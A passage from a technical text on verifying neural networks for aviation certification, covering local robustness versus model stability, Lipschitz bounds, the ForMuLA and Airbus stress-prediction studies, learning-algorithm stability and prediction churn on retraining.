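Dividing the margin by its Lipschitz constant gives a distance within which the decision cannot change. At (1, 0.5), this distance is 1 / 2 = 0.5, which equals the robust radius. Elsewhere, it can be smaller than the robust radius. At (0.2, 1), y is 1.2, so the calculation guarantees robustness for distances below 0.6. But the alarm is on everywhere in the ODD where x2 is above 0, so the nearest input in the ODD with the alarm off is 1 away. The calculation assumes that the output falls as steeply as the Lipschitz constant allows, and here it falls more slowly.

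### When the two claims coincide

At a single input, we can rewrite a claim about how much the output changes as a claim about a decision. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) does this for a network that predicts mechanical stresses in an aircraft from the loads on it, to help adapt maintenance to each aircraft. The network has 216 inputs, 81 outputs and 165 neurons in two hidden layers. The claim at each test point is that every predicted stress stays between a lower and an upper limit if the inputs change by up to 5 percent.

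This classifies a predicted stress as too low, acceptable or too high. If the prediction stays "acceptable" throughout the perturbation set, the network is both locally robust in this classification and stable at this input. The same verifiers, and programs that search for counterexamples in classifiers, therefore work for both properties.

About 45 percent of the 1,000 test points failed, and a search for counterexamples found all of them. A point fails if even one of the 81 stresses leaves its limits, and Ducoffe reports that about 40 percent of the outputs caused the failures. Ducoffe calls the property "local stability", which fits because it limits how much the output changes, but only around one input.

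The equivalence does not hold for a classifier over the whole ODD. Suppose the output is the alarm itself, with 1 for on and 0 for off. With any tolerance below 1, the alarm must be the same for any two neighbouring inputs. Only an alarm that is always on or always off can meet this requirement, for the same reason that no useful classifier is robust everywhere. The developer has to claim stability for the scores instead, or exempt inputs near a decision boundary.

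*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* describes one such exemption. The classifier gets an extra output that means "not robust here", and the robustness requirement doesn't apply where this output is at least as high as every class score. The exemption can also cover meaningless inputs, such as images of pure noise. But a network could meet the requirement by exempting every input, so the developer also has to check how often it exempts realistic ones.

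### One input or all pairs of inputs

The two properties also differ in logical form. Local robustness at (1, 0.5) is a claim about every x' near that input, where the alarm is known to be on. Each x' passes or fails by itself, so a single run of the network on a failing x' refutes the claim.

Model stability compares the outputs for two inputs, x and x', neither of which is fixed. A counterexample always takes two runs, because any single output is consistent with a stable network. For example, if the engine-part network estimates 900 hours for some set of readings, a network that always estimates 900 hours would give the same output, and that network is perfectly stable. The estimate shows a problem only when compared with another, such as 500 hours for almost the same readings.

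In computer science, a hyperproperty is a claim that compares several runs of a system. Stability over the ODD is a hyperproperty, and so is a limit on the Lipschitz constant. A developer who checks each output against a correct answer may find every error acceptable, yet miss two neighbouring inputs with errors in opposite directions. The developer has to test inputs in pairs to find them.

A verifier can check pairs of inputs by analysing two copies of the network together, one for x and one for x', with the inputs constrained to differ by at most δ. It then searches for a pair whose outputs differ by more than τ. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* expresses conditions on the inputs and outputs as small neural networks. This is possible because ReLUs can compute the larger of two numbers: max(a, b) = b + max(0, a - b).

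The second copy makes the search much harder. Two copies of a network with 300 ReLUs have 600 in total, so the number of possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs rises from 2^300 to 2^600. Fewer of these combinations can be ruled out in advance, because more ReLUs are unstable over a whole ODD than close to one input.

Simple bounds also become much looser. Over the ODD of the small network, interval bounds show only that y lies between -3 and 3. A verifier that bounds each copy separately therefore has to allow for a difference of 6 between the outputs, although noise of 0.3 can change the output by at most 0.6. To get a useful answer, a verifier has to account for how close x and x' are.

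A stability claim is difficult to state for some networks. ISO/IEC explains that developers verify local properties more often than global ones because local properties are easier to specify. A collision-avoidance network takes distances, angles and speeds, so its developer can write down a permitted range for each input. A runway camera produces millions of pixel values, and no set of per-pixel ranges separates realistic pictures of a runway from random noise. If the developer includes every possible picture, the verifier may reject the network because of a pair of pictures that no camera would take.

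## How the stability of a trained model is verified

The easiest way to check stability is to fix one of the two inputs. The developer picks an input x, such as a recorded set of sensor readings, and uses bound propagation to find the range of outputs for all inputs within δ of x. The model is stable at x if both ends of that range are within τ of f(x).

In the small network, y is 1 at (1, 0.5). With noise of up to 0.1 on each input, x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 between 0.4 and 0.6. Interval bounds put y between 0.6 and 1.4, so they can't prove that y stays within 0.2 of 1. Linear bounds can, because both sums stay positive, so y is exactly 2 × x2, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

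This proof covers every noisy version of one reading, but it doesn't cover noise at other readings, such as (1.5, -0.3). The developer can cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) by dividing it into boxes, bounding the network's Lipschitz constant, or analysing two copies of the network together.

### Dividing the ODD into boxes

The developer can cover the ODD with small boxes and check them one by one. Because noise can move x' outside the box that contains x, the developer bounds the output twice, over the box itself for x and over the box widened by δ on every side for x'. The largest difference between a value in the first output range and a value in the second is an upper bound on how much the output can change for any x in the box.

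In the small network, if each box has width w, x and x' are at most w + δ apart. The Lipschitz constant is 2, so with exact bounds the largest gap is 2w + 2δ. With noise of δ = 0.1 this is 0.2 + 2w, where 0.2 is the true limit and 2w comes from using boxes. To prove a tolerance of 0.3, the boxes can be at most 0.05 wide. The ODD is 2 wide in both directions, so the proof needs 40 × 40 = 1,600 boxes. Interval bounds would fail at any width, because in some boxes they give a largest gap of 0.4 + 4w, which is always above 0.3.

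The number of boxes is the number of parts per input raised to the power of the number of inputs:

| Network | Inputs | Boxes with 2 parts per input | Boxes with 40 parts per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 2 | 4 | 1,600 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 32 | 102 million |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 30 | 1.1 billion | about 10^48 |
| Airbus stress prediction | 216 | about 10^65 | about 10^346 |

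A verifier that checked 1,000 boxes per second would need 28 hours for 102 million boxes, which is feasible. For the stress network, even cutting each input range in half would create too many boxes to check. Proofs over a whole domain are therefore mostly limited to systems with few inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the cersyve benchmark, in which verifiers have to prove safety conditions for every state of a control system, but each state has only two to six variables.

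Developers can save work by starting with large regions of the input space and splitting only those where the proof fails. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a method of this kind from Collins Aerospace for networks with few inputs and known input ranges. For each region, a solver tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold. If the solver fails, the developer samples or generates more data and splits the region. Collins tried the method on an avionics function.

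Clavière's method limits the network's error, which also limits its instability if the developer knows how sensitive the right answer is to changes in the input. For example, if the engine-part estimate is never wrong by more than 10 hours, and a difference of half a degree changes the part's actual life by at most 5 hours, then an error of half a degree can change the estimate by at most 10 + 5 + 10 = 25 hours.

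### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

A bound on the Lipschitz constant covers all pairs of inputs without any boxes. The quickest way to get one is to multiply the norms of the layers. For the ℓ∞ distance, a layer's norm is the largest total obtained by adding up the absolute weights in each of its weighted sums. In the small network, this total is 2 for x1 + x2, x1 - x2 and h1 - h2, so both layers have norm 2. ReLUs never enlarge a change, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 2 × 2 = 4.

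The true constant is 2. At (1, 0.5), where y is 1, the product guarantees a robust radius of 1/4 = 0.25, while the true constant guarantees 1/2 = 0.5. For noise of 0.1, the product limits the change in y to 0.4, twice the true limit.

The product is too large because no single disturbance is the worst case for both layers. Raising h1 by 0.2 requires both inputs to rise by 0.1, but lowering h2 by 0.2 requires x1 to fall by 0.1 while x2 rises. In a deep network, these overestimates multiply. If each of ten layers contributed a factor of 2, the final bound would be about 1,000 times too large.

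A better bound keeps track of how the changes in h1 and h2 are related. When the input changes, h1 changes by s times the change in x1 + x2, for some s between 0 and 1, because a ReLU's slope is never outside that range. Similarly, h2 changes by t times the change in x1 - x2. The change in y is therefore

(s - t) × (change in x1) + (s + t) × (change in x2)

If neither input changes by more than δ, this is at most (|s - t| + s + t) × δ, which equals 2δ times the larger of s and t. Neither s nor t exceeds 1, so the upper bound is 2δ, which gives the true constant.

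With hundreds of ReLUs, there are too many combinations of slopes to check by hand or by brute force. LipSDP, a method from 2019, turns the problem into a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle. It measures input changes by their Euclidean length. For the small network, let u and v be the changes in the two sums, and p and q the changes in h1 and h2. Then p is between 0 and u, and q is between 0 and v, so p(u - p) and q(v - q) are never negative. The change in y is p - q, and the following equation always holds:

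2u² + 2v² - (p - q)² = 4p(u - p) + 4q(v - q) + 2(u - p)² + 2(v - q)² + (p + q)²

No term on the right can be negative, so (p - q)² is at most 2u² + 2v². That sum is 4 times the squared length of the input change, so y changes by at most 2 times that length. The solver chooses the multipliers of p(u - p) and q(v - q), here 4 and 4, that give the smallest Lipschitz bound. On this network, the product of the layers' Euclidean norms is also 2, so LipSDP doesn't improve the bound. It helps in networks where the worst disturbances for different layers don't coincide.

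LipSDP requires solving a large problem, because its main condition applies to a matrix with a row for every input and every ReLU. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists an image classifier with 12,288 inputs and 172,296 ReLUs. Storing every entry of the matrix for this classifier, at 8 bytes each, would take about 270 gigabytes before the solver started. Because each layer connects only to the next, later methods such as ECLipsE can replace the large problem with a chain of small ones. This is faster but may give a looser bound.

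Sensor noise causes another loss because it usually affects all inputs at once. If each of n inputs can be off by δ, the Euclidean length of the change can reach √n × δ, which is almost 15 times δ for 216 inputs. Some later methods avoid this loss by working with the ℓ∞ distance directly.

Even the exact Lipschitz constant can greatly overestimate how much a model's output changes. In the previous section's example of a network with a single steep step, the output never changes by more than 0.6, but the constant gives a limit of 180 or more for noise of 0.3. Developers can prevent such steps by limiting the weights during training, which Ducoffe lists among the ways to make the Airbus networks more stable. Any Lipschitz bound describes the trained model in exact arithmetic, so the effects of rounding on the device need to be analysed separately.

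### Analysing two copies of the network

To compare x and x' directly, the developer can join two copies of the network into a larger one whose inputs are x and the noise d. The larger network runs one copy on x and the other on x + d, then subtracts the first output from the second. Stability then means that the larger network's output stays between -τ and τ for every x in the ODD and every d up to δ. For the small network, the developer can verify this single claim about a network with four inputs instead of checking the 1,600 boxes.

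Bounding each copy separately gives a limit of 6 on the change in y, so the verifier needs to track the differences between the copies. Using simple intervals for these differences, with noise of 0.1, both sums change by at most 0.2, so h1 and h2 also change by at most 0.2, and y by at most 0.4. Adding slope information reduces this limit to the true maximum of 0.2.

If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits on the ReLUs of both copies. If h1 is active in both, its change equals the change in x1 + x2; if it is inactive in both, it doesn't change; and if it is active in only one, its change lies between zero and the change in x1 + x2. When the noise is small, each ReLU is usually in the same state in both copies, so a verifier that uses this has far fewer difficult cases than there are combinations of states.

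Until recently, standard tools were poorly suited to checking such claims. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition's old file format could not express a property that uses the same network more than once. They describe one benchmark that still compares two inputs, for networks that estimate the size of database query results or choose the quality of a video stream. Its proposers presumably built the comparison into the network.

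The 2026 competition introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a format that allows several networks and several uses of one network. Four benchmarks require it, each with 50 problems and an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Judging by their names, monotonic_acasxu appears to compare two inputs to a collision-avoidance network, and isomorphic_acasxu appears to compare two networks. The original ACAS Xu networks are far smaller than the image classifiers that verifiers can handle around a single input.

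α,β-CROWN earned the maximum of 600 points across the six benchmarks in this part of the competition, so no tool did better on any of these four. But Ladner and colleagues score each tool relative to the best one, so full marks don't show how many problems it solved. Only six of the 13 tools appear in the ranking for this part, compared with all 13 in the regular part.

### Monotonicity

A model is monotonic in an input if raising that input never lowers the output, or never raises it. In the small network, y never falls when x2 rises, because the weights of x2 in the four formulas for y are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The network isn't monotonic in x1, whose weight is 1 in one formula and -1 in another.

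Stability limits the size of a change in a model's output but not its direction, so it is useful to check monotonicity as well. For example, if a bearing vibrates more each week, a network could raise its estimate of the remaining life by 10 hours every time and still be stable for a tolerance of 20 hours. A monotonicity check would find this fault. Conversely, an estimate that drops from 900 hours to 500 when the vibration increases slightly is monotonic but unstable.

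Proving monotonicity first can make stability easier to check. If the output never rises when any input rises, its maximum over a box is at the corner where every input is smallest, and its minimum is at the opposite corner. Two runs of the network then give exact limits on the output over the box without a verifier, but the number of boxes still grows just as quickly.

### The ForMuLA study of bearing life

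EASA and Collins Aerospace published the ForMuLA study in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, it applied formal methods and statistical techniques to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimates.

The convolutional network takes a time series of sensor measurements as input. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, says the study verified stability, robustness and monotonicity. He uses "stability" for the effect of small disturbances around the training data, and "robustness" for the response to inputs near the edge of the ODD. This robustness is again different from local robustness, because the network estimates a number of hours instead of making a decision that must stay the same.

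Collins also turned the task into a competition benchmark, with three networks of about 5,500 to 28,000 neurons. The properties are of three kinds:

- The estimate stays within limits when 2 to 16 inputs change by 5 to 40 percent.
- The estimate moves in the right direction when the inputs shift by 5 to 20 percent.
- The estimate lies in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges.

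The competition calls properties of the first kind "robustness", while *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024), which covers the same task, calls them "stability". They describe a limited form of stability at one input. Each network takes at least 400 input values, so when 16 vary, at least 384 stay fixed. Real sensor noise would affect every measurement in the series.

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) describes how Collins verified the network. Collins replaced each claim about the whole domain with a set of claims about inputs from the test data. For each input, it bounded the output over the permitted changes. It also ran simulations to search for counterexamples. If the bounds are too loose and the search finds no counterexample, the claim remains undecided, and the network may still be unstable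 there.

EASA's summary presents the study as concrete evidence that formal methods can help meet the agency's objectives. It doesn't give the share of claims each method settled, and it lists the tools' scalability as an open challenge. The bearing benchmark was still part of the competition in 2026, with 62 problems and an average of just under six minutes for each.

### The Airbus study of aircraft stress

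*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) gives complete figures for the stress networks mentioned in the previous section. These networks are surrogate models, which imitate a slow engineering simulation. Airbus had previously checked their stability by running them on random inputs near each test point, which took a lot of computation and left some nearby inputs unchecked.

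The researchers allowed each of the 216 loads to change by 5 percent. If the original prediction was no larger than 10 in absolute value, it could change by at most 1. Larger predictions could change by at most 5 percent. They then ran three methods in sequence on 1,000 test points:

1. An attack followed the network's gradients to push each of the 81 stresses above its upper limit or below its lower limit.
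2. CROWN computed linear bounds for the points that survived the attack. If every stress stayed within its limits, the point was stable.
3. A mixed-integer solver searched for an exact answer for the remaining points, with up to 300 seconds for each.

The results for two of the networks differ mainly in how much work remained for the solver. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Result | Network trained for 2 epochs | Network trained for 500 epochs |
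|---|---|---|
| Refuted by the attack | 442 points (44.2%) | 448 points (44.8%) |
| Proved by CROWN | 554 points (55.4%) | 529 points (52.9%) |
| Proved by the solver | 4 points (0.4%) | 23 points (2.3%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 |
| Time for the whole sequence | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for the solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The attack alone would have left more than half of the points undecided, and CROWN alone would have left 446 and 471. The solver alone settles every point, but it is 3 to 16 times slower than the sequence. A simple attack was enough here, but Ducoffe and colleagues say that more stable networks may need stronger attacks.

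Longer training did not improve stability, and it made the exact proofs harder. The solver needed about 1 second for each of the 4 points left over in the first network, and 13 seconds for each of the 23 points left over in the second. These networks are small enough for a laptop processor, so the times don't apply to much larger ones.

The requirement itself may explain some of the failures. Suppose the true stress is 2 × A - B, where the loads A and B are both 100, so the stress is 100. If A is really 105 and B is 95, the stress is 115. Errors of 5 percent in the loads have changed the correct answer by 15 percent, so even a perfect network would fail the test. This can happen wherever loads partly cancel each other out, which must be common with 216 loads.

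The tolerance also drops from 1 to about 0.5 as soon as a prediction exceeds 10, and reaches 1 again only at 20. This probably helps explain why most of the study's counterexamples involved predictions above 10. The researchers suggest investigating looser limits.

In November 2024, Ducoffe described attempts to make the networks more stable by retraining them. One approach adds the inputs found by attacks to the training data. The developer labels each with either the original stress or the nearest permitted value. Another includes CROWN-style bounds in the training objective. Airbus tried this on separate networks for the five most troublesome stresses, and Ducoffe reports that the attacks' success rate fell by 5 to 10 percent.

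### From test points to the whole ODD

Both studies proved stability only around test points, so the networks could be unstable between those points. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge this and say that researchers are working on extending the methods to continuous domains. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues leave two tasks to future work: testing how well their local claims substitute for the original claim, and bounding the error.

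Dividing the ODD into boxes fully answers this objection for systems with few inputs. Cofer made a similar distinction in 2023, when he proposed that simple networks could eventually perform even the most critical functions if they have a small number of sensor inputs with known ranges. He excluded images and said that complex networks could not yet meet the objectives.

Cofer also suggests that developers of simple systems could test the whole ODD at high resolution, or round every input to a value from the training data. Dense testing alone leaves small gaps, which rounding closes because the network then receives only inputs from a finite list. A developer can run the network on all of these inputs and compare the outputs for any two where noise could change one into the other.

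For the stress network, the realistic option is to estimate stability statistically. The 1,000 test points have the same distribution as the training data, which Ducoffe and colleagues consider representative of operation. If the points are also independent, the 558 stable ones imply, with 95 percent confidence, that the first network is stable at 52.7 to 58.9 percent of the inputs it will receive in operation. Undecided points would widen this range, because each might be stable or unstable.

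A network that passes at every point supports a much stronger statistical claim. To show with 95 percent confidence that no more than one input in a million is unstable, a developer needs about 3 million independent points without a failure. CROWN took 3.3 seconds for 1,000 points, so checking 3 million would take less than three hours on the same machine. Collecting the points is harder, because successive measurements from one flight resemble each other and so aren't independent.

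Even then, the result shows how often instability occurs but not where. EASA's stability objective covers the whole ODD, including its edge cases, and the unstable inputs might all belong to one rare situation. If one load case in 100,000 comes from a hard landing, a random sample of 1,000 has a 99 percent chance of containing none, so the developer has to add hard-landing cases and verify stability at those points too.

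## The stability of the learning algorithm

Learning-algorithm stability limits how much a network changes when its developer retrains it on slightly different data or under slightly different conditions. It differs from model stability, which limits how much noise can change the output of a single trained network.

One finished network is not enough to determine how stable the learning algorithm is. One algorithm might ignore its data and always return the small network y = h1 - h2. Another might return the same network for the current training set, but return h2 - h1 if anyone changes a single label. The first algorithm is perfectly stable and the second is highly unstable, yet their current weights are identical. To tell them apart, someone has to retrain on changed data or analyse the training procedure.

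The first algorithm is stable but useless, like a constant classifier. A stable learning algorithm doesn't guarantee a stable model either, because it could return the same unstable network every time.

### Uniform stability

Theorists have studied this property since the 1970s, mainly because it helps predict how a model will perform on new data. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) defines several versions, of which uniform stability is the strictest. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. An algorithm has uniform stability β if removing any one example from any training set of a given size changes the loss on any input by at most β. Replacing an example means removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β.

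Suppose an algorithm always predicts the average of its n training values, which lie between 0 and 1, and the loss is the absolute error. Removing one value moves the average by at most 1/n, so β is 0.001 for 1,000 examples. An algorithm that always predicts the largest training value has a β of 1 for any number of examples, because the largest value could be 1 while all the others are 0.

Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that uniform stability limits the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. If the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the new inputs, then with probability at least 1 - p

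average loss on new inputs ≤ average training loss + 2β + (4nβ + M) × √(ln(1/p) / 2n)

where M is the largest possible loss. For the bound to shrink properly as n grows, β has to fall in proportion to 1/n.

Regularised regression meets this condition. It minimises the average training loss plus a penalty, λ times the squared size of the model, which for a linear model is the sum of its squared weights. Its uniform stability is at most

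β = σ²κ² / (2λn)

Here κ is the greatest Euclidean length of an input, and σ is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the prediction. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and its gradient changes by 2λ per unit of change in the weights. One example contributes a gradient of at most σκ/n, so removing it moves the weights by at most σκ/(2λn). The prediction then changes by at most κ times that distance, and the loss by at most σ times the change in the prediction.

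With λ = 0.1, σ = κ = 1, a loss of at most 1 and 95 percent confidence, the numbers are:

| Training examples | β | Amount the bound adds to the training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005 | 0.03 |

With 1,000 examples the bound is nearly useless, because the loss can't exceed 1. For squared errors with targets between 0 and 1, β is four times as large, and the bound adds more than 3. A stronger penalty of λ = 1 lowers the 0.82 in the first row to 0.12, but it also holds the weights closer to zero, which usually makes the model fit its training data less well.

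A separate test set gives a much better estimate of performance than a generalisation bound based on stability. With 1,000 fresh examples and a loss of at most 1, a standard bound adds only 0.04 to the average test loss, whether or not the learning algorithm is stable. Under objective LM-14, EASA has developers check their anticipated generalisation bounds against test data. This check is useful because, according to EASA's *MLEAP* report, which outside contractors wrote, some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with how well the network generalises. For LM-11, the objective on learning-algorithm stability, β is more useful than the generalisation bound because β limits the effect of changed data on every input.

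For a classifier with a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, β can only be 0 or 1, so Bousquet and Elisseeff apply the definition to the classifier's score. For a support vector machine, which also minimises a penalised loss, removing one of 1,000 examples changes any score by at most 0.005 with the constants above. One can also average the change over inputs. If a nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the 5 closest training examples, removing one of 1,000 examples changes its answer on at most 0.5 percent of new inputs, on average.

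### Stochastic gradient descent

The formula for β doesn't apply to neural networks, because their loss is not a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights. Developers usually train them with some form of stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm picks a training example or a small batch and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on it. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) analyses this procedure directly.

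They compare two training runs that start from the same weights and pick examples in the same order, on datasets that differ in one example. At any step, the chance of picking the example that differs is 1 in n. When that happens, the two sets of weights can move apart by at most 2αL, where α is the step size and L limits how steeply the loss changes with the weights. At all other steps, both runs use the same example. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough, those steps never widen the gap. Adding up the expected growth gives

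β ≤ 2L²/n × (sum of all step sizes)

Hardt and colleagues define β by replacing an example instead of removing it. With L = 1, a constant step size of 0.01 and ten passes through the data, β is at most 0.2 for any n, because the number of steps grows in proportion to n. Halving the step size or the number of passes halves the bound.

Without convexity, even steps on identical examples can widen the gap. The proof then relies on a delay. With 100,000 examples, the chance that training reaches the changed example within the first 1,000 steps is at most 1 percent. If the step size has shrunk a lot by the time training reaches it, the runs have little opportunity to diverge. For losses between 0 and 1 and a step size of at most c/t at step t, Hardt and colleagues prove that after T steps

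β ≤ (1 + 1/(sc)) / (n - 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(sc + 1)) × T^(sc/(sc + 1))

where s limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The result depends heavily on s. With 1,000 examples, ten passes and c = L = 1, the bound is 0.28 if s is 1. If s is 10, it is 5.1, which is worthless for a loss that never exceeds 1. Increasing the data to 100,000 examples, still with ten passes, only reduces the 5.1 to 3.3.

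Deep networks fit these assumptions poorly:

- A ReLU has a bend, where the slope jumps, so a ReLU network generally has no finite s.
- Layers multiply one another's weights, so the loss gets steeper as the weights grow and no single L covers all weights. Developers can impose a limit by clipping large gradients, but clipping doesn't remove the bends.
- A step size of c/t means that step 10,000 is at most a ten-thousandth of c. Developers generally keep steps much larger than that, and Hardt and colleagues used constant step sizes in their own experiments on small photographs.
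- Many developers use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Hardt and colleagues left open whether it harms stability, a question that *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) takes up.

The definition also averages over the algorithm's random choices. An algorithm that ignores its data and returns random weights would have a β of 0, because changing the data doesn't change its average loss. Yet two runs of it could produce models that give different predictions on almost every input. Proving that β is small therefore can't show that a network is insensitive to its random starting weights, which EASA lists as a possible source of instability.

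Hardt and colleagues also trained pairs of networks on datasets that differed in one example, using the same random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training). The distance between the two sets of weights grew more slowly than the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth, so they call their bounds pessimistic. The weights diverged faster when the changed example appeared early in training. These experiments support the explanation behind the theorem, but the researchers measured weights and average errors, not how many individual predictions changed.

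### What happens when developers retrain

Other researchers have counted the predictions that change when a model is retrained. They have called these changes "prediction churn" since 2016, when they were mainly concerned with web companies that often retrain their classifiers. In 2021, researchers held the training data fixed and traced churn to starting weights, the order of examples and hardware. In recent experiments, churn was sometimes large even when average accuracy barely changed.

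In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) took networks already trained on ordinary photographs, replaced the last layer with random weights, and trained the whole network on medical images. For each of 20 combinations of image type and network design, they trained 50 networks that differed only in those random weights. Statistical tests could not distinguish the accuracies of the networks in each group, apart from two networks for abdominal scans. Yet the share of images on which at least two of the 50 networks disagreed ranged from 1.2 percent for one design on blood cells to 50 percent for another on breast ultrasound.

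An image counts as unstable if even one of the 50 networks disagrees with the rest, so the 50 percent figure would be lower with fewer networks. The accuracies also differed more than the tests suggest, by up to 16 percent for one design on breast ultrasound. The tests probably didn't detect this because there were too few images. The blood-cell result is more reassuring, but those networks were about 99 percent accurate, which left little room for disagreement.

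In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained small networks ten times for each of nine chemistry datasets, each time on a new random sample drawn with replacement from the same training set. Between two retrainings, accuracy differed by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, while the predicted class changed for 8.0 to 21.8 percent of the test examples.

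Average accuracy hides these changes because most of them cancel out. On one dataset, two retrained networks disagreed on 39 of the 242 test molecules (16.1 percent). With only two classes, exactly one network is right about each of the 39. If one is right about 21 and the other about 18, their accuracies differ by only 1.2 percentage points.

This is a harsh test of stability because two such samples share only about 40 percent of the original examples, whereas uniform stability concerns a change to one example. The results show what might happen if a company collected all its data again, and they probably overstate the effect of correcting a few labels.

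Churn seems to depend strongly on how often a classifier is wrong. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two independently trained networks should disagree about as often as each makes errors, if their confidence is well calibrated. In the chemistry experiments, churn was between half and four-fifths of the error rate on every dataset. They also found that larger networks were noticeably more consistent only where they were more accurate. But agreement doesn't prove correctness, since all 50 networks gave the same wrong answer for some images.

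Developers can also reduce churn by averaging several networks. When Prastalo and Jablonka trained five networks on different samples and averaged their outputs, churn fell by 40 to 54 percent on every dataset. Averaging five networks trained on the same sample with different starting weights did not help consistently, which suggests that most of the churn came from the data rather than the starting weights. Prastalo and Jablonka also trained two networks together with a penalty for disagreement, which cut churn from 16.1 to 5.7 percent on the dataset they used to tune the method. The device has to run five networks for averaging, or two for joint training, instead of one.

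### Certified bounds on changed training data

A certified bound covers every permitted change, not only those tried in retraining experiments, much as a verifier covers every input in a perturbation set.

Uniform stability already provides such a bound for a support vector machine. With 1,000 examples and the constants above, correcting one label changes any score by at most 2 × 0.005 = 0.01, and correcting ten changes it by at most 0.1. Any input with a score more than 0.1 from the boundary therefore keeps its class, whichever ten labels were wrong.

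Neural networks need a different approach. Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training data into separate parts, trains one network on each part, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part according to the example's content, so adding or removing one example doesn't move the others and can change only one network's vote.

Suppose 100 networks vote on a runway picture, with 70 for "occupied", 20 for "clear" and 10 for "uncertain". At worst, each affected network switches from "occupied" to "clear", which narrows the lead of 50 by 2. After 24 switches the vote is 46 to 44, so "occupied" still wins. Adding or removing up to 24 training examples therefore cannot change the answer. Correcting up to 24 labels cannot change it either, provided the rule that assigns examples to parts ignores labels. Replacing a picture can affect two parts, the one it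 leaves and the one its replacement joins, so the guarantee covers only 12 replacements.

Twenty-four examples would be only about 0.05 percent of a training set of 50,000 pictures. To cover a correction of 1 percent of the labels, or 500 pictures, the developer would need more than 1,000 networks even if they all agreed, with fewer than 50 pictures to train each. Such networks would probably be poor at recognising trucks. The guarantee also applies to the vote, so the device has to run all the networks. It requires completely repeatable training too, because a new seed could change every vote at once.

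Interval bounds can instead cover a single network. At each training step, the developer computes an interval for every weight that includes every value the weight could take under the permitted changes to the data. The final intervals contain every network that training could have produced under those changes, and a verifier can then bound those networks' outputs.

The difficulty is that the intervals widen. Consider a model with a single weight w, which it outputs as its prediction. It has ten training values, one of which could be anything from 0 to 1, so their average is uncertain by 0.1. Each training step moves w halfway to the average:

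new w = w - 0.5 × (w - average)

The uncertainty in w never exceeds 0.1, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of w as unrelated, so each step multiplies the width by 1.5 and adds 0.05. After ten steps, the interval is 5.7 wide. The developer can simplify this formula to 0.5 × w + 0.5 × average and get the right answer, but in a deep network each gradient depends on all the weights in a complicated way, and training can take many thousands of steps. Tighter bounds, large batches and clipped gradients slow the widening, but the results are likely to be useful only for small networks, short training and few changed examples. The bounds also cover only one seed and one order of examples.

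### Evidence a developer could use

For regularised regression and support vector machines, a developer could give EASA a calculated β as direct evidence of stability. It covers every input and every change to one training example, and calculating it takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The developer still has to show that the program finds the minimum that the formula assumes.

For a deep network, the bounds of Hardt and colleagues are too loose to give useful numerical guarantees. They still support training choices such as smaller steps, fewer passes over the data, clipped gradients and a penalty on large weights. Partition voting could support a claim of stability to a few wrong labels if the deployed system makes its predictions by that vote.

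For most networks, the main evidence will have to come from retraining. EASA's objective requires an analysis rather than a proof, and its list of possible disturbances can serve as a plan for the experiments. The developer would retrain the network after changing one thing at a time: the seed, a small share of the labels, a few of the training examples, then the tuning choices. Each time, the developer should record the average accuracy and how much the outputs change on individual inputs. For the engine-part network, the second measure could be the largest change in the estimate for any test engine.

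The number of retrainings determines how strong the claim can be. Suppose the developer retrains the network 59 times, each time with a random seed and random label corrections, and no estimate for any test engine moves by more than 20 hours. The developer can then be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of such retrainings would stay within that limit. If the developer retrains only ten times with the same result, they can be 95 percent confident only that at least 74 percent would.

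These experiments are still needed when the seed is fixed, because repeatable training can be unstable. On the same data, software and hardware, a fixed seed can make training reproduce exactly the same weights, which helps with the repeatability that EASA also wants. But the second algorithm described at the start is repeatable and still reverses its output when one label changes.

A retrained network also needs new proofs of local robustness and model stability, even if its predictions barely change. In Le and Cao's experiments, even a new seed made a large difference to provable robustness.

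## What execution-time verification has to establish

A bound on execution time may still hold after retraining, unlike a proof of robustness or stability. Retraining often changes only the weights, and a program usually takes as long to multiply by 0.7 as by 0.8.

### Execution time and its maximum

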